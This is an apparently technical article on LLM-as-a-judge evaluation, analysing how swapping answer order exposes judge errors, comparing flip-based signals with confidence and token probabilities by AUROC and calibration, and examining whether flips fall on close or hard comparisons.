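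Two judges don't fit the pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro has one of the lower error rates on JudgeBench, but swapping reveals 58% of its error. PairRM, an older reward model, has a high error rate of 45.7%, but its mistakes mostly have nothing to do with order, and swapping reveals only 14% of its error.

A second test uses the swap flip rates that Norman and colleagues published on JudgeBench for 17 judges, along with how often each judge matched the labels. Dividing half the flip rate by the error rate gives a rough flagged share, because their agreement measure leaves out ties and the flips and errors come from separate runs. Norman and colleagues also suppressed the built-in reasoning of several models.

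The two most accurate judges in that study, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had the lowest flagged shares, 28% and 25%. Among the other judges, flagged share had little relation to accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked third in accuracy, with an error rate of 8%, but its flagged share was about 53%. Qwen 3 8B was wrong more than four times as often, yet its share was nearly the same, at 52%. Llama 3.3 70B was nearly as inaccurate as Qwen, but its share was 38%. Across all 17 judges, the rank correlation between error rate and flagged share was only about 0.2.

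The flagged share often falls as judges improve, and it is low for the best judge on JudgeBench in each study, but a particular judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its flagged share. The share may also differ for the same model under a different prompt or settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 2.0% of JudgeBench pairs for Norman and colleagues and on 12.9% for Li and colleagues. This is possibly because Norman and colleagues' judges wrote out their reasoning, while Li and colleagues' gave only a verdict and probabilities.

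### When the wrong answer is better presented

RM-Bench, another benchmark in Li and colleagues' study, shows how changing the items can alter the flagged share while the judge stays the same. It contains each preferred and rejected answer in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting such as headings and lists. For each of 500 prompts, the researchers compared every style of the preferred answer with every style of the rejected one, in both orders, which makes 9,000 judgments.

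In a third of the pairs, the rejected answer has the more elaborate style. On these pairs, JEV was wrong on 23.4% of judgments and flipped on 9.6% of pairs, so the flagged share is 21%. On the remaining pairs, it was wrong on 12.6% of judgments and flipped on 7.9% of pairs, for a flagged share of 31%. The error rate was nearly twice as high when style was misleading, but the flip rate was only about a fifth higher. Most of the extra errors therefore came from pairs that JEV got wrong in both orders, as we would expect from a bias that follows the answer when the order is swapped.

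GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on 2.0% of all RM-Bench pairs when the order was swapped, and about 9% of its judgments were wrong. About 11% of those wrong judgments were on pairs where its verdict changed, similar to its share on RewardBench.

### When the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that every flip is between a right verdict and a wrong one. A judge that can call ties may instead flip between the wrong answer and a tie. If the question has one right answer, both verdicts are errors, so the pair contributes a whole error instead of half of one, and *f*/2 understates the error that flips reveal. Li and colleagues avoided this by not offering ties.

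With more than two answers, a judge can also switch from one wrong answer to another. Li and colleagues gave JEV 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 with four answers each, and rotated the answers so that each one appeared once in every position. JEV chose the same answer all four times on 87 prompts, and 112 of its 400 verdicts were wrong. The 13 prompts on which its choice changed account for at most 52 of those errors, four on each. At least 60 errors therefore came from prompts where its choice never changed, so JEV was wrong all four times on at least 15 of those prompts. The flagged share of errors is at most 46%, but we can't calculate it exactly without the verdicts on each prompt.

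Failed calls can distort the result even more. Qwen3.6 27B returned valid verdicts in both orders for only 263 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs, and it flipped on 21 of those (8.0%). Counting every pair with a failed call as a flip too raises the flip rate to 30.9% and the flagged share from 33% to 72%. Most of that increase comes from badly formatted outputs and technical faults, which are easy to detect without swapping and give no evidence of which answer the judge prefers.

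It is just as easy to overestimate *w*. Qwen3.6 was wrong in both orders on 21 of the 263 valid pairs, or 8.0%. It was right in both orders on 63.1% of all 350 pairs, and subtracting this and the 8.0% flip rate from 100% gives 28.9%, but most of that remainder is failed calls.

Suppose a label mistakenly names the worse answer as the better one. If the judge flips, it agrees with the label in one order and disagrees in the other, so the pair adds half an error whether or not anyone corrects the label. If the judge picks the better answer in both orders, the pair is wrongly counted as two errors. If it picks the worse answer in both orders, it matches the label, and a real error is left out of *w*. Reversed labels therefore change *w* but not *f*/2. When the judge is usually right, they mostly inflate *w*, so swapping seems to reveal a smaller share of the error than it does.

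Some pairs have no clear winner because both answers are acceptable. A flipped verdict on such a pair is harmless, and counting one of the two verdicts as an error overstates both the judge's error rate and the number of errors found by swapping.

### What a low flip rate says about error

Without labels, the rule puts a judge's error rate between *f*/2, if every verdict that stays the same after the swap is right, and 1 − *f*/2, if every such verdict is wrong. GPT-6 Astra's flip rate of 0.9% on JudgeBench therefore puts its error rate between 0.4% and 99.6%. The upper end is implausible for such a capable model, but we know that from other evidence about the model, not from the swap.

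A high flip rate is much more informative. Qwen3 32B flipped on 34.7% of JudgeBench pairs, so if each pair has one right answer, its error rate must be at least 17%. That is a reason to reject it for this kind of task before labeling any pairs, but a low flip rate alone is not a reason to accept a judge.

Skywork, the last judge in the table, is the clearest case, because swapping reveals none of its errors. It scores each answer without seeing the other and picks the one with the higher score, so the order of the answers can't change its verdict and its flip rate is always zero. Its error rate is 6.0% on RewardBench, among the lowest in the table, but 28.9% on JudgeBench.

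The same thing can happen with multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues looked at wrong answers that their models gave consistently when the questions were altered. When the change was to the order of the options, the models chose the same wrong option every time on each of these questions. The sample favors this result, since it contains only answers already classed as consistent, but the result does rule out the possibility that the models were switching between different wrong options, which a finer measure would catch.

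The same arithmetic limits how much a judge can gain from seeing both orders. Even a method that corrected every flipped pair would leave *w*, the share of pairs the judge gets wrong in both orders. In one order, JEV was wrong on 10.1% of the 1,850 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench. When Li and colleagues averaged its probabilities over the two orders and took the more probable answer, the error rate fell to 9.4%. Correcting every flip would have lowered it only to 7.2%.

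## How well does inconsistency rank errors next to other signals?

A flip only sorts verdicts into two groups. A judge's label probabilities (the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B") or its stated confidence can rank all its verdicts from most to least suspect. We can compare these signals using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which works for any score, including a yes or no.

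AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error by the judge has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct verdict, counting ties as half. A warning score unrelated to error has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every error above every correct verdict has an AUROC of 1.

### Turning a flip into an AUROC

Let *h* be the flagged share and *a* the false-alarm rate, the share of correct verdicts that fall on flipped items. The error has the higher score if it is flagged and the correct verdict isn't, which has probability *h*(1 − *a*). The correct verdict has the higher score with probability (1 − *h*)*a*. Everything else is a tie, so

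AUROC = 1/2 + (*h* − *a*)/2.

On JudgeBench, 27% of JEV's errors (39 of 143) fell on flipped pairs, compared with 7% of its correct verdicts (39 of 557). The AUROC of a yes/no signal such as a flip is 0.5 plus half the difference between these two rates, which gives 0.60. On RewardBench the rates are 25% and 2%, and the AUROC is 0.62.

Those scores are weak mainly because flips miss most errors. A flag that catches 27% of errors could score no more than 0.64, even with no false alarms. False alarms matter more for a judge that flips often. A judge that always picks the first answer flips on every item, so the flag catches every error but also flags every correct verdict, and the AUROC is 0.5.

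### Flips against the confidence of a single call

Li and colleagues defined a judge's confidence as the probability of the label it chose. JEV returns this probability directly, while the other language models estimated it themselves. JEV's confidence on single calls had an AUROC of 0.875 on RewardBench and 0.745 on JudgeBench, far above the 0.62 and 0.60 for flips, even though detecting a flip takes two calls.

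The next table makes the same comparison for all fifteen language models in the study. The values in the flip columns come from applying the formula above to the published flip and accuracy figures, averaged over the two orders. Rounding makes these values uncertain by about 0.01.

| Judge | RewardBench: flip | Confidence | JudgeBench: flip | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.65 | 0.873 | 0.63 | 0.912 |
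| GPT-6 Astra | 0.54 | 0.894 | 0.53 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.865 | 0.61 | 0.905 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.61 | 0.855 | 0.63 | 0.864 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.65 | 0.867 | 0.64 | 0.848 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 0.856 | 0.67 | 0.774 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.66 | 0.805 | 0.66 | 0.757 |
| JEV | 0.62 | 0.875 | 0.60 | 0.745 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.793 | 0.74 | 0.674 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.58 | 0.883 | 0.76 | 0.631 |
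| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.69 | 0.692 | 0.65 | 0.626 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.65 | 0.840 | 0.71 | 0.607 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.698 | 0.64 | 0.599 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.635 | 0.64 | 0.595 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.67 | 0.628 | 0.60 | 0.538 |

On RewardBench, confidence ranks errors better than a flip does for eleven of the fifteen judges, usually by a wide margin. The two signals are practically level for three judges, and the flip is clearly ahead only for GPT-4.1 mini. The results on JudgeBench are more evenly divided, with the flip ranking errors better for the seven judges at the bottom of the table.

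Flips outperform confidence by the widest margin for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On JudgeBench, the judge stated a confidence of 0.9 or more on 68% of its errors, so its confidence was little help in spotting them. Swapping revealed 58% of its errors, with a 7% false-alarm rate. This advantage may not carry over to other material, since on RewardBench the same judge's confidence scores 0.883 and its flips only 0.58.

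Small differences in the JudgeBench columns mean little, because there are only 350 pairs and the best judges make few errors on them. GPT-6 Astra made 24 errors in the original order, too few to distinguish its 0.907 from GPT-5.4's 0.912.

### What confidence adds on stable verdicts

Half of the verdicts on flipped pairs are wrong, and JEV's least confident verdicts were wrong nearly as often. Li and colleagues pooled the preference pairs with 3,000 answers from HaluEval, where the judge checks an answer against supplied evidence. JEV's confidence was below 0.6 on 214 of the pooled items, and 45% of its verdicts on those items were wrong. Unlike a flip, confidence also ranks the verdicts that didn't change.

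That ranking can flag many of the stable errors. After the researchers averaged JEV's probabilities over the two orders, only seven of all its errors on JudgeBench had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so at least 45 of its 52 stable errors there fell below 0.9. On RewardBench, at least 62 of 82 did. But a threshold of 0.9 also sets aside 65% of all JudgeBench pairs and 25% of all RewardBench pairs.

Li and colleagues ran twenty-one open-weight models that, like JEV, return a probability without writing any text, and tested them on the same material. JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 with RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval pooled, which is within the range of 0.73 to 0.86 for the models with 26 to 31 billion parameters.

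### Votes and probabilities

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) directly compare swap agreement with probabilities in *SCOPE*. They used four open-weight judges and 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks with human labels: MT-Bench, RewardBench, and Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. They removed ties and told the judge to output only its verdict, so that they could read the model's raw scores for the tokens "A" and "B" and rescale them into two probabilities that add up to 1.

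They compared four warning signs. The simplest is the probability of the chosen answer in one order. The second, swap agreement, records only whether the two orders gave the same verdict. The third, their own *bidirectional preference entropy*, averages the probabilities from both orders. The fourth is the judge's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The table gives the range of AUROC over the three benchmarks.

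| Judge | One order's probability | Swap agreement | Both orders averaged | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66–0.73 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.48–0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.70–0.74 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.45–0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.71–0.80 | 0.71–0.77 | 0.73–0.82 | 0.46–0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74–0.75 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.47–0.49 |

Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders ranked errors better than swap agreement did for every judge on every benchmark, by 0.016 to 0.105. Both methods use the same two calls and give the same verdict, so the difference comes entirely from keeping the probabilities instead of reducing each call to a vote.

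The probability from a single call, with the answers in one order, ranked errors at least as well as swap agreement did. Its AUROC was higher in eleven of the twelve combinations of judge and benchmark and equal in the twelfth. The two signals were scored on slightly different sets of errors, because the verdict from both orders is a little more accurate than the verdict from one.

To compute the score, let *p*₁ be the probability that the judge gives to one particular answer when that answer comes first, and *p*₂ the probability it gives to the same answer when it comes second. The average is *p̄* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2, and the entropy is

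*s* = −[*p̄* ln *p̄* + (1 − *p̄*) ln(1 − *p̄*)].

This is largest, at about 0.69, when *p̄* is 0.5, and falls to zero as *p̄* approaches 0 or 1. Entropy rises steadily as the larger of *p̄* and 1 − *p̄* falls, so it ranks items exactly as the averaged probability would. The gain in AUROC comes from the averaging. A few made-up pairs show how the score differs from a vote:

| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | Flip? | *p̄* | Entropy |
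|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | No | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | No | 0.575 | 0.68 |
| 0.98 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.715 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Swap agreement rates the pairs in the first two rows as equally safe, although the judge had only a slight preference in the second. It also ranks the third row as more doubtful than the second, while entropy ranks the second as more doubtful. In the third row, the judge strongly favors an answer in one order and is almost undecided in the other, which is arguably better evidence than a slight preference in both orders.

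Averaging a judge's probabilities over the two answer orders hides whether the judge has no preference or strongly prefers a position. A judge that gives an answer a probability of 0.5 in both orders gets the same entropy as one that gives it 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other. This hardly matters for ranking errors, since neither judge's scores indicate which answer is better.

Averaging has a smaller advantage, or none, in other tests. Badshah and colleagues also tested the two smaller Qwen models on JudgeBench, where every signal was weak. Swap agreement scored 0.59 and 0.58, and averaging scored 0.58 and 0.60. With Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to compare answers, the probability from one order scored 0.816 on RewardBench, and the average of both orders scored 0.795.

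### Five runs and five imaginary annotators

Rerunning a judge several times gives a finer score than one swap, but the score is still coarse. With five runs and two possible verdicts, the majority's share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%.

Badshah and colleagues ran the two smaller Qwen judges five times per pair at temperature 0.7 and used the majority's share as confidence. In five of six combinations of judge and benchmark, AUROC was at or below 0.5, so agreement between runs predicted correct verdicts no better than chance, or slightly worse. But the majority verdict was also much more accurate than the verdict from averaged probabilities, 84% against 74% for the 7B model on MT-Bench. Majority voting rarely improves a judge that much, so the two conditions may have differed in some other way, which makes the result only a weak reason for caution about resampling.

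An earlier method varied the prompt between runs. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) started from the observation that human evaluation usually collects several opinions on each item and treats disagreement among them as a warning. They imitated this by showing the judge a few examples of one person's preferences before each run, with a different person's examples in each. For *N* such *simulated annotators*, the confidence in the verdict on item *x* is

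*c*(*x*) = max over *y* of (1/*N*) Σⱼ *p*(*y* | *x*, examples from annotator *j*),

where *y* is one of the two possible verdicts. In words, we average the probability of each verdict over the *N* prompts and take the larger average. The main experiments used five annotators with five examples each.

The judges are now long out of date. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests to chat assistants, simulated annotators gave GPT-4-turbo an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.642 for its label probability in a single call and 0.550 for its stated confidence. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, the AUROCs were 0.755, 0.731 and 0.548 respectively. Weaker models gained too. On AlpacaEval, Mistral 7B's AUROC was 0.632 with simulated annotators and 0.457, worse than chance, with label probability.

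The judge may not have been modeling human tastes. Jung and colleagues repeated the test with the same examples but randomly assigned preferences, which described nobody. GPT-4-turbo still scored 0.705 on AlpacaEval, keeping more than three-quarters of the gain over its single-call probability. Most of the benefit there came from varying the prompt and averaging, much as a paraphrase test would. On TL;DR, random preferences scored 0.734, barely above the single call, so the content of the examples mattered more.

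Badshah and colleagues tested simulated annotators on the two smaller Qwen judges and got AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.69. In all six combinations, the probability from a single ordinary call had a higher AUROC, even though simulated annotators take five calls with longer prompts. But their version counted votes, while the original formula averages probabilities. Swap agreement does much worse when it counts votes, so this comparison probably understates how well the original method works.

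### Asking the judge how sure it is

In *SCOPE*, the judges' stated confidence identified errors about as well as chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5 on all three main benchmarks. The models that Jung and colleagues tested did only slightly better, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.61. If stated confidence were still this weak in general, a flip would be the best signal available to anyone who can't see a model's token probabilities.

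In the JEV study, stated confidence ranked errors much better for the strongest judges than for the GPT-4.1 models. On JudgeBench, it scored 0.538 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.599 for GPT-4.1, but 0.864 for GPT-5.2 and about 0.91 for the three later OpenAI models.

One likely reason is that the newer models reason before they answer. The four judges in the study that did no reasoning and had to write down their probabilities (both GPT-4.1 models, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.5 27B) all scored below 0.70 on both benchmarks, while every reasoning model scored at least 0.79 on RewardBench. But reasoning alone is not enough, because two of the reasoning models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8 27B, scored only 0.631 and 0.607 on JudgeBench. The reasoning models are also mostly newer, so these figures don't establish that reasoning caused the higher scores.

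In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) found a similar change between model generations in the grading of single answers. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, scored summaries that experts had rated. As the criterion became more subjective, the newer models' stated confidence fell less in its correlation with the experts' ratings than a score computed from token probabilities did. Hsiao's prompt tells the judge that it has been overconfident in the past and asks it to argue for both verdicts before choosing. Older models became less accurate under these instructions, while newer ones lost little accuracy. The study measured correlation, not AUROC for errors, so its results can't go in the same table.

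Bidirectional preference entropy, as its inventors computed it, requires token probabilities, which some models don't return. Hsiao notes that Claude models have never returned them and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Users of those models can still average the probabilities that the judge states in each order, as Li and colleagues did.

### Why good calibration is not enough

Many studies of confidence report calibration instead of AUROC. A well-calibrated judge is right on 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence.

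A judge's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without indicating which verdicts are wrong. If a judge is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. Llama 3.1 70B came close to this on RewardBench in *SCOPE*. Its stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than averaged probabilities (an error of 0.059 versus 0.062), but had a much lower AUROC (0.485 versus 0.761).

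This limits what we can learn from an otherwise promising method, the *linear probe*. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear formula to a judge's internal activations at the last token of its output to predict whether the verdict is right. Training the formula requires labelled verdicts and access to the model's internals, but it then takes almost no compute to run. The paper compares the probe with the judge's stated confidence and with agreement across ten runs.

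On JudgeBench, which the probes were not trained on, the probe for Llama 70B had a calibration error of 0.077, compared with 0.145 for stated confidence and 0.22 to 0.24 for agreement across ten runs, depending on how the researchers measured agreement. On RewardBench the probe did worse than these other methods, with an error of 0.067 against 0.041 to 0.052, because it underestimated how likely the judge was to be right. Radharapu and colleagues point out that calibration is a separate task from telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Their main results show that ten-run agreement can overstate a judge's accuracy, but they don't show whether a probe would rank the judge's errors better than a flip would.

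*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of fourteen judges on JudgeBench. For GPT-4o, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 39 percentage points for stated confidence, 45 for token probabilities and 47 for agreement across ten runs. Agreement would be this overconfident if GPT-4o repeated many of its wrong verdicts. These gaps may be overstated, though. One model, Mistral-Nemo, had an accuracy of 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the study used the usual JudgeBench scoring. That scoring counts every flip as an error, so it makes a confident judge that flips look more overconfident.

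### Does a flip add anything to confidence?

A judge's flips, where its verdict changes when the order of the two answers is swapped, may carry the same information as its confidence. If the judge flips only on pairs where its confidence was already low, swapping adds little to what a single call shows. Swapping is more useful if the judge flips on pairs where its confidence was high, because it then reveals errors that a confidence check would have missed.

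JEV belongs to the first group. Li and colleagues found that it flipped on 46% of the pairs where its confidence in the original order was below 0.6, but on only 3 of the 1,293 pairs where its confidence was 0.9 or more. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would therefore have set aside 92 of the 95 pairs on which it flipped, after one call each. All 23 of GPT-6 Astra's flips were also on pairs where its confidence was below 0.9. Other judges often flipped at high confidence. The table below gives the share of each judge's flips that happened at a confidence of 0.9 or more, with RewardBench and JudgeBench combined. It also gives the AUROC of confidence from one order and of confidence averaged over both orders.

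| Judge | Flips at 0.9 or more | AUROC, one order | AUROC, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 131 of 187 (70%) | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 of 152 (64%) | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 77 (52%) | 0.817 | 0.905 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 of 208 (38%) | 0.715 | 0.807 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 48 of 140 (34%) | 0.776 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 45 (16%) | 0.873 | 0.888 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28 of 230 (12%) | 0.631 | 0.775 |
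| JEV | 3 of 95 (3%) | 0.863 | 0.858 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 23 (0%) | 0.896 | 0.894 |

Averaging both orders raised Qwen3.5's AUROC by 0.14 and left JEV's and GPT-6 Astra's flat. The results differ because averaging changes the ranking most when a judge confidently favors whichever answer comes first. Suppose a judge gives 0.95 to the first answer in both orders. After one call, its verdict ranks among the least likely to be wrong, but the average over both orders is 0.5, which ranks it among the most likely. If the judge had given 0.55 to the first answer each time, one call would already have ranked the verdict among the likely errors, and the second would hardly have moved it.

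Qwen3.5 flipped its verdict on 131 pairs where it had been confident, and we estimate that about half of its original verdicts on them, or about 65, were wrong. It made about 228 errors in the original order, so swapping the order exposes more than a quarter of them, even though it was confident in those verdicts. The same calculation for JEV gives one or two errors out of 187.

Confident flips don't explain every gain. GPT-4.1 mini improved as much as Qwen3.5, although only 12% of its flips came at a confidence of 0.9 or more. Its confidence from one order was close to useless, and it flipped on 230 pairs, which left plenty of room to improve at lower confidence. Averaging also smooths out noise in the probabilities on pairs that don't flip, and we can't separate that effect from the effect of the flips using these figures.

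Calling each judge a second time, with the order switched, can change which judge looks most useful. With one order, GPT-6 Astra's confidence ranked its errors much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did (0.896 against 0.817). With both orders, Gemini was slightly ahead (0.905 against 0.894).

The open-weight judges in *SCOPE* fall between these cases. On the three main benchmarks, averaging the judge's probability over both orders improved on using a single order by about 0.025 on average. Qwen2.5 14B gained 0.05 to 0.07, and Llama 3.1 70B gained less than 0.01. Those gains are small for twice as many judge calls, but they may still be worthwhile when the score has to support a guaranteed limit on the error rate, which is why Badshah and colleagues wanted it.

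Better ranking can come with worse calibration. In the four-answer test by Li and colleagues, averaging JEV's probabilities over the four rotations raised AUROC from 0.815 to 0.854, but it also raised calibration error from 0.046 to 0.106 and lowered accuracy from 72% to 70%. A threshold chosen for probabilities from single calls may therefore not work for averaged ones.

A few hundred unlabeled pairs, judged in both orders, are enough to show how a judge's flips are distributed across its confidence levels. If many flips occur at high confidence, as with Qwen3.5, swapping the order can reveal errors that the confidence from a single call doesn't. Even if a judge never flips when confident, its confident verdicts may still be wrong.

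## Are flips concentrated on close or hard comparisons?

A comparison is *close* when the two answers are nearly equal in quality. Sensible raters could pick either, so the label may be arbitrary. A comparison is *hard* when one answer is definitely better but finding out which takes work, such as running code or checking a calculation. A flip matters less on a close comparison, where neither verdict is far wrong, than on a hard one, where one of the two verdicts is a real mistake.

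Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, describes flips on both hard and close comparisons. GPT-4.1 judged answers from two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. For one hard comparison, a programming problem, Yorke ran both programs on the problem's three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three. The judge still gave the failing program a decisive win in May, then reversed its verdict when Yorke repeated the test in August. Three other comparisons were close, at least in correctness, because both answers passed every check that Yorke applied. In each of these, both answers won at least once as Yorke varied the judge and its instructions.

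Earlier we treated a verdict as the sign of the sum of the quality gap, bias and noise. A close comparison has a small quality gap, while a hard one has a large gap, but the judge detects little of it. Noise can decide the verdict in either case, so a flip alone doesn't show whether the comparison was close or hard.

### Five hundred prompts and seventeen runs

Yorke's main experiment used 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of demanding user requests, and kept the two models' answers fixed. The published win rate of one model against the other is close to 50%, so we should expect many near-ties.

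In each run, GPT-4.1 compared the two answers to every prompt in both orders, choosing among five verdicts from "significantly better" for one answer to "significantly better" for the other. Yorke scored these from −2 to 2 and averaged the two orders. A positive score is a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one is a win for o3-mini, and zero is a tie. The margin is the absolute value of the score.

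The judge worked under eight sets of instructions, which combine three choices:

- Arena-Hard's own criteria, or criteria that put accuracy first
- reasoning before the verdict, or the verdict label alone
- no description of the task, or a sentence calling it coding assistance

Yorke ran the default setup (Arena-Hard's criteria, with reasoning and no description) three times and each of the others twice, for a total of 17 runs. All the runs took place on one day in October 2026, at temperature zero, on a fixed version of the model.

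The default setup's total score barely changed across three runs, with GPT-4.1 mini scoring 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100. But on average, two of these runs gave different outcomes on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favor of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favor of o3-mini, so most of the changes cancelled out in the total. The winner switched on only 2.0% of prompts, and the other changes were into or out of a tie.

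Changes were much more common where the judge had a weak preference:

| Margin | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome changed on a rerun | 43.4% | 33.8% | 17.6% | 4.3% | 5.5% |

Yorke took each prompt's margin from a run that wasn't used to count the changes, so the pattern isn't circular. Some of it is still arithmetic, because a prompt with a score of 0 changes outcome if the score moves by half a point, while a score of 2 has to fall by two points to become a tie. Even so, about one in twenty of the judge's strongest preferences changed.

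*Pinned and Still Unstable* also reports that flips concentrate on close calls, but it defines a close call as any item on which ten runs were not unanimous. In its first pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro was unanimous on 40 of 50 items, and on the other ten, 32% of pairs of runs disagreed. One dissenting run in ten would produce 20% disagreement and two would produce 36%, so the judge probably had a clear majority verdict on most of these items too. This is evidence that flips recur on the same few items, but not that the answers to those items were close in quality.

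### Fewer flips, more ties

The next table compares Yorke's eight setups. The last column shows the share of outcomes that differ from the default, minus the average of that setup's and the default's rerun rates. This leaves the part of the difference that reruns don't explain.

| Setup | Changed on its own rerun | Ties | Differs from default | Beyond reruns (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.2% | 18.5% | – | – |
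| Default, coding description | 17.7% | 18.2% | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | 19.3% | 21.1% | 26.9% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first, coding description | 19.3% | 19.3% | 28.2% | 7.9 |
| Label only | 5.6% | 43.5% | 41.6% | 28.2 |
| Label only, coding description | 7.0% | 41.0% | 37.7% | 23.6 |
| Accuracy first, label only | 2.0% | 52.7% | 46.6% | 35.0 |
| Accuracy first, label only, coding description | 3.4% | 50.6% | 44.3% | 32.0 |

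The judge gave the same verdict on repeated runs far more reliably when it output only a label, but it also declared more than twice as many ties. When Yorke switched from the default setup to label-only output, the verdict changed from a winner to a tie on 31.4% of prompts, from a tie to a winner on 6.2%, and from one winner to the other on 4.0%. The label-only instructions also no longer asked the judge to write its own answer and look for mistakes, so the missing explanation may not be the only cause of these changes.

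These extra ties are weak evidence that the answers were close. A judge that doesn't reason through a problem may miss a real difference between the answers and score a hard comparison as a tie. A tie can also come from a flip. If the judge slightly prefers whichever answer comes first, the two orders score +1 and −1, which average to zero.

The accuracy-first criteria changed more than a quarter of the outcomes but moved the total by only half a point. The coding description had a smaller effect, mostly on the mathematics prompts, for which it was false. Averaged over the seven alternative setups, new instructions changed the outcome on more prompts than reruns did, by about 19 percentage points at a margin of 0, 23 at a margin of 1, and 8 to 10 at the two highest margins. Rewording therefore affects many prompts on which the judge had a moderate preference, as well as the near-ties.

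Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results (26.4%) had the same outcome in all 17 runs. Yorke notes that a consistent outcome isn't necessarily correct, and the study has correctness labels for only the four prompts with checkable answers. Flips were concentrated where the judge's preference was weak, but Yorke says that either ambiguous prompts or an unstable judge would produce this pattern.

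### Closeness and difficulty both cause flips

Feng and colleagues tested judges on the same questions with two sets of answers. In the first set, six models of very different ability answered each question. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so the answers were closer to one another. Swapping the order of the answers changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict on 7.2% of pairs in the first set and 25.0% in the second. For GPT-5-Chat, the share rose from 14.3% to 43.6%. For people, it rose from 14.5% to 33.2%, but different people saw the two orders, so this figure measures disagreement between raters.

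Feng and colleagues call the single-model version the hard one, but it differs mainly in having closer answers. Its comparisons also took more work, with people needing 10.4 minutes for each, compared with 7.3 minutes when the answers came from different models.

Difficulty can cause flips even when the answers are not close in correctness. Each JudgeBench pair contains one right answer and one wrong one, yet fourteen of the fifteen language models that Li and colleagues tested flipped more often on JudgeBench than on RewardBench. The exception was GPT-6 Astra, which also had one of the two lowest error rates on JudgeBench. Unlike closeness in quality, difficulty depends on the judge, so a comparison that GPT-4.1 gets wrong may be easy for GPT-6 Astra.

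Some flips have little to do with how close or hard the comparison is. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compares two simple models of what happens when the answers are swapped. In one, the judge usually follows a preference based on content, so its verdicts in the two orders disagree at most half the time, as in the earlier model of repeated runs. In the other, the judge ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability *q*. Its verdict flips if it chooses the same position both times, so the flip rate is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². This is never below 50%, and at *q* = 0.9 it is 82%.

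A judge that flips on well over half of all pairs must therefore be choosing by position, as Laya English did on JudgeBench. Its flips aren't concentrated on close or hard comparisons, because it flips on nearly everything. Below 50%, the flip rate alone isn't enough to distinguish noise from a milder position bias.

### Accuracy by difficulty

With labels, we can see which items the judges get wrong. Li and colleagues measured an item's difficulty for JEV and GPT-6 Astra by counting how many of the other 13 language models in their study got it wrong. The items come from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval. We calculated the last two columns from the published accuracies.

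| Other judges wrong | Items | JEV right | GPT-6 Astra right | Share of JEV's errors | Share of GPT-6 Astra's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,286 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 1% | 2% |
| 1–2 | 639 | 95.5% | 95.8% | 5% | 6% |
| 3–5 | 359 | 71.9% | 85.0% | 18% | 11% |
| 6–9 | 255 | 40.8% | 56.1% | 27% | 23% |
| 10–13 | 311 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 49% | 58% |

JEV and GPT-6 Astra are almost always right when all the other judges are right. About half of JEV's errors and more than half of GPT-6 Astra's are on the 311 items that at least ten other judges get wrong.

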